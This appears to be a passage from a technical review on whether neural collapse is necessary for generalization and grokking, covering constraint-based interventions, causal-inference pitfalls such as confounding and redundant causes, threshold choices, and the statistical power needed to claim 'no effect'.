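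Kazanskii measured effective dimensionality, which equals m if the features vary equally in m directions and not at all in others. In every run, it fell to half its initial value before the network generalized. In the ordinary runs, however, it reached that point at around 15,000 to 25,000 steps, and the networks generalized at around 250,000 to 500,000. Halving the dimensionality is evidently not enough to make a network generalize promptly.

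The penalty also doesn't encourage neural collapse, and partly works against it. With 97 classes, the features of a perfectly collapsed network form a simplex ETF of 97 points, which varies equally in 96 directions. The network is penalized for the variance outside the d* permitted directions, which is a third of the total at d* = 64 and five-sixths at d* = 16. The circle that Tan and colleagues found on modular addition spans only two directions, so it incurs no penalty. A layer in which the classes are thoroughly mixed also incurs no penalty, as long as its features lie in at most d* dimensions.

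The clusters may still have tightened as a side effect, since the penalty removes any within-class scatter in the weaker directions. Kazanskii found that the average distance from each feature vector to its ten nearest neighbours fell as soon as the penalty started. Each class had about 29 training examples, so full NC1 would bring this distance to zero. But the distance also falls if examples of different classes crowd together, so the drop doesn't show which of the two happened.

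### Speeding up grokking by limiting feature length

Tiwari and colleagues got a speed-up from a different constraint. With cross-entropy, a network that has fitted its training set can keep lowering the loss by making its features longer, without changing their directions. To discourage this, they added a multiple of

(‖h‖ − √d)² / d

to the loss, where h is the vector of activations in a hidden layer and d is its number of entries. With d = 512, the penalty is zero when the vector has a length of about 22.6, whichever way it points. Two examples of the same class can therefore point in opposite directions at no cost.

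On addition modulo 97, fully connected networks with this penalty generalized after 2,460 epochs on average, about 6.3 times faster than those with strong weight decay. The speed-up was 1.5 times for a small transformer, and 2.3 times for a ten-million-parameter language model learning to add three-digit numbers, compared with the same model without the penalty. The fully connected networks eventually reached 100% test accuracy with either the penalty or strong weight decay, so the penalty improved only their speed. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because in a comparison with normalization methods, Tiwari and colleagues give 6,167 epochs for what appears to be the same penalized network, which would make it only 2.5 times faster than strong weight decay.

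Tiwari and colleagues report that the penalty raised the effective rank of the representations from 135 to 443, whereas Kazanskii's penalty reduced the number of dimensions. They say they computed the rank from batches of 256 examples, but 256 vectors can't span 443 directions, so the figure must come from some other calculation, and it can't show how tightly the classes clustered. A rank of 443 for the penultimate-layer features would be striking evidence against the need for collapse, because fully collapsed features of 97 classes take only 97 different values and so have a rank of at most 97.

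The penalty also made the solutions much flatter, lowering the trace of the Hessian from 42.5 to 1.4, so flatness might explain the speed-up instead. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. Their comparison with layer normalization is evidence against the flatness explanation, at least when flatness is measured by the trace. The networks with layer normalization generalized after about 8,000 epochs even though their trace was 57.9, higher than that of the networks that only memorized.

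Yıldırım (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, takes the constraint further by forcing the activations onto a sphere, which the paper also describes as a way to accelerate grokking. The comparison networks with standard normalization took 51,240 to 54,160 epochs on average. Tiwari and colleagues classify this hard constraint as rank-reducing and their own as rank-preserving. If that is right, limiting feature length can speed up grokking whether or not the features are confined to fewer dimensions. Neither constraint uses class labels, so a faster run is not evidence of tighter classes unless someone also measures NC1.

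## What these experiments can and cannot show about necessity

Researchers who suppress collapse, encourage it or track when it appears don't always mean the same thing by "necessary". The table separates four claims and gives each a short name.

| Claim | What would refute it | Where the refutation could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: every trained network that generalizes has collapsed | One trained network that generalizes with loose clusters | Any training run, including a grokking run in which accuracy rises before the clusters tighten |
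| Recipe: networks trained in one particular way can't generalize without collapsing | One network trained that way that does | Runs that block collapse and leave the rest of the recipe alone |
| Mechanism: a certain kind of network comes to generalize because it collapses | Such networks generalize just as soon and just as well without collapse, and nothing else has taken its place | Runs that block collapse in networks that normally show it, plus a search for substitutes |
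| Benefit: collapse adds at least a stated amount to accuracy | A difference that is reliably smaller than that amount | Many runs at several levels of collapse, with everything else equal |

The universal claim implies the recipe claim for every recipe, so a single good counterexample refutes the universal claim. The mechanism and benefit claims could still be true. For example, the ResNet-18 that Han and colleagues trained with a penalty on collapse bears on the universal claim and on the recipe claim for one way of training on CIFAR-10. It has little bearing on Sakamoto and Sato's explanation of grokking, which is a mechanism claim about a different network and task. Testing that explanation would require penalizing collapse during a grokking run.

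No number of runs can prove that a property is necessary, because the next run might be an exception. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports that spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the features spread over the available directions, fell before the network generalized in all ten main runs. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for this result, so nearly a third of such runs could still break the pattern.

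### What a clean intervention requires

A barometer falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both. If someone moves the needle by hand, the weather stays the same, which shows that the reading doesn't cause the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to explain why an intervention can reveal more than a correlation. It also lists four conditions, due to the philosopher James Woodward, that an intervention has to meet. Applied to collapse and accuracy, they are:

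- The intervention alone determines how far the network collapses.
- It affects accuracy only by way of collapse.
- Nothing that affects accuracy by another route also influences the intervention.
- It leaves the other causes of accuracy unchanged.

A drug trial without a placebo breaks the rule that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. Patients may recover because they expect the treatment to help, even if the drug does nothing.

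Researchers can easily protect a penalty on collapse from outside influences by fixing its strength before training and using the same random seeds with and without it. It is harder to make the penalty the only thing that determines collapse, because cross-entropy still tightens the clusters. It is also harder to make the penalty affect only collapse, because the penalty's gradient reaches every layer and can change what the early layers learn.

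A network with loose clusters that classifies new images well is a counterexample to the claim that generalization always requires neural collapse, whatever else the penalty did to the network. But if accuracy drops, any of the penalty's side effects could be responsible, rather than the lack of collapse.

Another difficulty is that NCC combines the scatter within classes with the distance between them. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes the same difficulty with total cholesterol. One component, HDL, protects against heart disease and another, LDL, promotes it, so two ways of reaching the same total can have different effects on health.

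Suppose two classes have two-dimensional Gaussian features with a variance of 1 in each dimension, and their means are 4 apart. The boundary lies halfway between the means. The table shows three ways to double the pairwise ratio used in NCC.

| Change to the clusters | Pairwise ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 2.3% |
| More scatter, all of it parallel to the boundary | 0.25 | 2.3% |
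| Twice the variance in both dimensions | 0.25 | 7.9% |
| Means moved from 4 to 2.83 apart | 0.25 | 7.9% |

A penalty on NCC rewards all three changes, although the first costs no accuracy.

### Weight decay as a common cause

Weight decay could cause both tight clusters and better generalization, by separate routes. Suppose half the runs use strong decay and half use weak decay. With strong decay, a network has a 90% chance of forming tight clusters and, independently, a 90% chance of generalizing. With weak decay, both chances are 10%. Over all the runs, 82% of the networks with tight clusters generalize, compared with 18% of those with loose clusters. Tight clusters have no effect on generalization in this example, and the association disappears among runs with the same decay.

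*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) has this problem with a different property. Xu compared transformers trained with a weight decay of 1.0, which grokked, with others trained without weight decay, which did not. One direction accounted for 70 to 90% of the variance in the weights' path during training in the networks that grokked, and for 15 to 30% in the others. Xu concluded that this concentration is specific to grokking, but it could equally be specific to weight decay.

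A better comparison is between runs with the same weight decay that differ only in their random seed. If the networks with tighter clusters still generalize sooner, weight decay can't explain the difference, although some other common cause might.

### When another route replaces the blocked one

Removing a cause doesn't prevent its effect if another cause is enough to produce it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) warns that experimenters who change one part of a neural network and observe the output will systematically miss causes that have a backup. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about switching off activations in a language model, and notes that such redundancy is common in biological and artificial networks.

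If a network generalizes despite a penalty on collapse, collapse isn't necessary for generalization, but an unpenalized network might still generalize because it collapses. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* draws a similar distinction about the dentate gyrus, a brain area that several studies had found unnecessary for recalling a memory. It argues that such a result shows only that an animal can recall a memory without the area under the conditions tested, and that activating the area may still be enough to trigger recall.

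In a classifier, the backup might even be collapse in another layer. Under a penalty on the penultimate layer, the earlier layers could still form tight clusters, which the last few layers could then scatter. Measuring NC1 in every layer would show whether this happens.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, made this kind of check in a study of class selectivity, which is how strongly a single unit prefers one class over the others. It is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. They subtracted α times the average selectivity from the loss, so a positive α encouraged selectivity and a negative α discouraged it. They checked whether discouraging selectivity in single units had merely moved it to weighted combinations of units. It had not, since even the most selective combinations they could find had become less selective.

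A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when it was cut by a factor of 20. A ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet gained over 2% from lower selectivity. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. The researchers concluded that selectivity is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good accuracy. The 2% loss could mean that a little selectivity helps, or that a strong penalty has side effects.

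Backups also complicate the argument that collapse leads to flatness and flatness to generalization. Even if both links hold, generalization need not depend on collapse. Mueller explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. In Han and colleagues' runs, the networks penalized for collapse stayed about as flat as the others, so they evidently had another way to become flat.

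### When blocking a property lowers accuracy

A drop in accuracy after an experimenter removes a property from a network does not prove that the network needed that property. Experiments on animals illustrate the problem. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats performed much worse. But rats with permanent damage to the motor cortex could still do the task 5 to 10 days after surgery.

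Experiments on zebra finches gave a similar result and an explanation for it. Silencing a brain area called Nif garbled the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to Nif sang normally two days later, without having practised. Otchy and colleagues found that the sudden loss of input from Nif disrupted HVC, a second area that the song does depend on, and that HVC recovered within days. A penalty on collapse or flatness could similarly lower accuracy by disrupting something else that accuracy depends on, even if neither collapse nor flatness is necessary.

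The length of an intervention also affects what it can show. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, researchers silenced the primary visual cortex of mice. Brief silencing made the mice much worse at detecting faint stimuli, but their performance recovered during sustained silencing. The researchers infer that mice normally use this area and that other areas can take over.

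A brief penalty on clustering late in training would test whether the network relies on its clusters, which bears on the mechanism claim. A penalty from the first step would test whether networks can learn to generalize without tight clusters, which bears on the recipe claim. Leavitt and Morcos give a similar reason for penalizing selectivity throughout training. Removing a selective unit from a trained network shows only how the removal affects a network that developed with that unit.

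Interventions in grokking experiments often delay generalization, and some researchers have treated such a delay as proof of necessity. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* describes an attempt to stop spectral entropy from falling by replacing each feature vector during training with 90% of itself plus 10% of another example's. All ten networks still generalized, after 19,420 steps on average instead of 14,360. When the size of the weights was also made to follow its usual course, 28 of 30 networks generalized, after 22,664 steps on average.

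The researchers nevertheless call the fall in entropy "necessary but not sufficient". They report that the mixing kept entropy above the level at which ordinary networks generalize. If it did, the networks that generalized anyway show that the fall is not necessary. If entropy fell to that level despite the mixing, the experiment shows only that mixing slows grokking. The researchers acknowledge that the mixing may also have altered the gradients, AdamW's estimates of gradient size and the behaviour of the attention layers.

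Xu also describes necessity as a "universal finding". Xu suppressed the part of each training step that lay outside the main directions in which the weights had moved during an ordinary run. This prevented grokking on modular arithmetic. On SCAN, which involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, removing that part only delayed grokking, while penalizing it prevented grokking within the allotted steps. When the task was counting open parentheses, both methods only delayed grokking.

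The delay on the parenthesis task is also hard to distinguish from chance. Removing the outside part raised the time to generalize from about 2,900 steps to about 4,500. Xu started both runs from the same weights, but ordinary runs from two other starting points took 4,400 and 7,500 steps.

A network that hasn't generalized when training stops might still do so with more training. A fully connected network in the spectral entropy study had not generalized after 80,000 steps, although its entropy had fallen far below the usual level. The researchers take this as evidence that low entropy is not sufficient for generalization. But Kazanskii's fully connected networks needed more than 300,000 steps to generalize on similar arithmetic, so 80,000 may have been too few.

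### Choosing a threshold, a measure and a data split

No finite training run reaches exact collapse, so the claim that every network that generalizes has collapsed is worth testing only with a threshold for how close to collapse is close enough. Whether the claim is true can depend on where researchers set that threshold.

In a simple example, two classes have means at a and −a on a line. The features of each class are Gaussian with variance s², and new examples come from the same clusters as the training examples. NC1 is then s²/a², and the error rate is the chance that an example lies more than a from its class mean in the direction of the other class.

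| NC1 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 |

If collapse means an NC1 below 1, it is necessary for an error below 15.9%, but only by arithmetic. If it means an NC1 below 0.01, the claim is false, because a network with an NC1 of 0.1 already gets more than 99.9% of examples right. Real clusters are messier, and those of new examples are usually wider than those of training examples. Still, accuracy on new data guarantees some separation of new examples. Leavitt and Morcos left the output layer out of their study for a similar reason, since a classifier's outputs have to be class-selective by definition.

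The claim therefore has to specify whether collapse is measured on training or test data. Han and colleagues define NCC on the training set, so their experiment concerns collapse on training data. They describe their penalized networks as generalizing "in the complete absence of NC", but they set no threshold for counting collapse as absent.

A common threshold is also awkward for NCC because NCC adds up the scatter of every example. Suppose the pairwise ratio, with scatter averaged over examples, is 0.01 for every pair of classes in CIFAR-10. NCC, by the definition Han and colleagues use, is then 4,500 on the full training set of 50,000 images but about 5.8 on a typical batch of 64.

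A claim about all four properties of collapse is much easier to refute than one about NC1. The spectral entropy study contains a counterexample to the stronger claim, although the study doesn't present it as one. Perfectly collapsed features of 97 equally common classes vary equally in 96 directions, which would give a spectral entropy of about 0.94 in the 128-dimensional feature space of those transformers. When the networks generalized on modular addition, their entropy averaged 0.609, equivalent to about 19 equally used directions, and it kept falling afterwards. These networks therefore did not have both NC1 and the simplex arrangement of NC2, but they may still have had tight clusters.

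### What "no effect" means

When two groups of networks have about the same average accuracy, the difference between them is still uncertain. Suppose an experimenter trains n networks with a penalty and n without, and accuracy varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points in each group. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the observed difference by

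t × 0.5 × √(2/n)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. For three runs in each group, t is 2.78 and the interval is ±1.1 points. If both groups average 78%, the penalty could plausibly have cost the network a full point of accuracy or gained it one. The standard deviation here is only an illustration, but three seeds is the number Han and colleagues used.

| Runs in each group | 95% interval, in points | 90% interval, in points |
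|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±1.13 | ±0.87 |
| 5 | ±0.73 | ±0.59 |
| 10 | ±0.47 | ±0.39 |
| 20 | ±0.32 | ±0.27 |

Three runs in each group are enough to test whether collapse is strictly necessary. If a network on CIFAR-10 could not generalize without collapse, blocking collapse should lower accuracy toward the 10% expected from guessing, a drop that would be clear even with an uncertainty of one point. But that is far too few runs to detect a small benefit, so finding no effect rules out only a large one. Papyan and colleagues saw a median gain of 0.35 points after training error reached zero, and some of that may have had other causes.

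These intervals account for variation between seeds but not for the choice of test images. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 78%, that choice gives each network's accuracy a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Testing both groups on the same images removes much of this uncertainty from the comparison, but perhaps not all.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two groups perform equally well, because a small or noisy experiment will usually find no significant difference even if the groups differ. In an equivalence test, the experimenter decides in advance on a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out any difference that large in either direction. In the most common version, two groups count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin.

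At this level of variation, three runs per group are too few to show that the groups differ by less than half a point. Even if the two averages were identical, the interval would be ±0.87 points. Twenty runs per group, the number Leavitt and Morcos trained for every setting, would be enough if the observed difference were below 0.23 points.

An experimenter would need about 36 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit as small as 0.35 points, assuming that collapse makes no difference. Han and colleagues report that each of their CIFAR-10 runs took about 10.5 hours on one A100 GPU, so the 72 runs would take about a month on that GPU.
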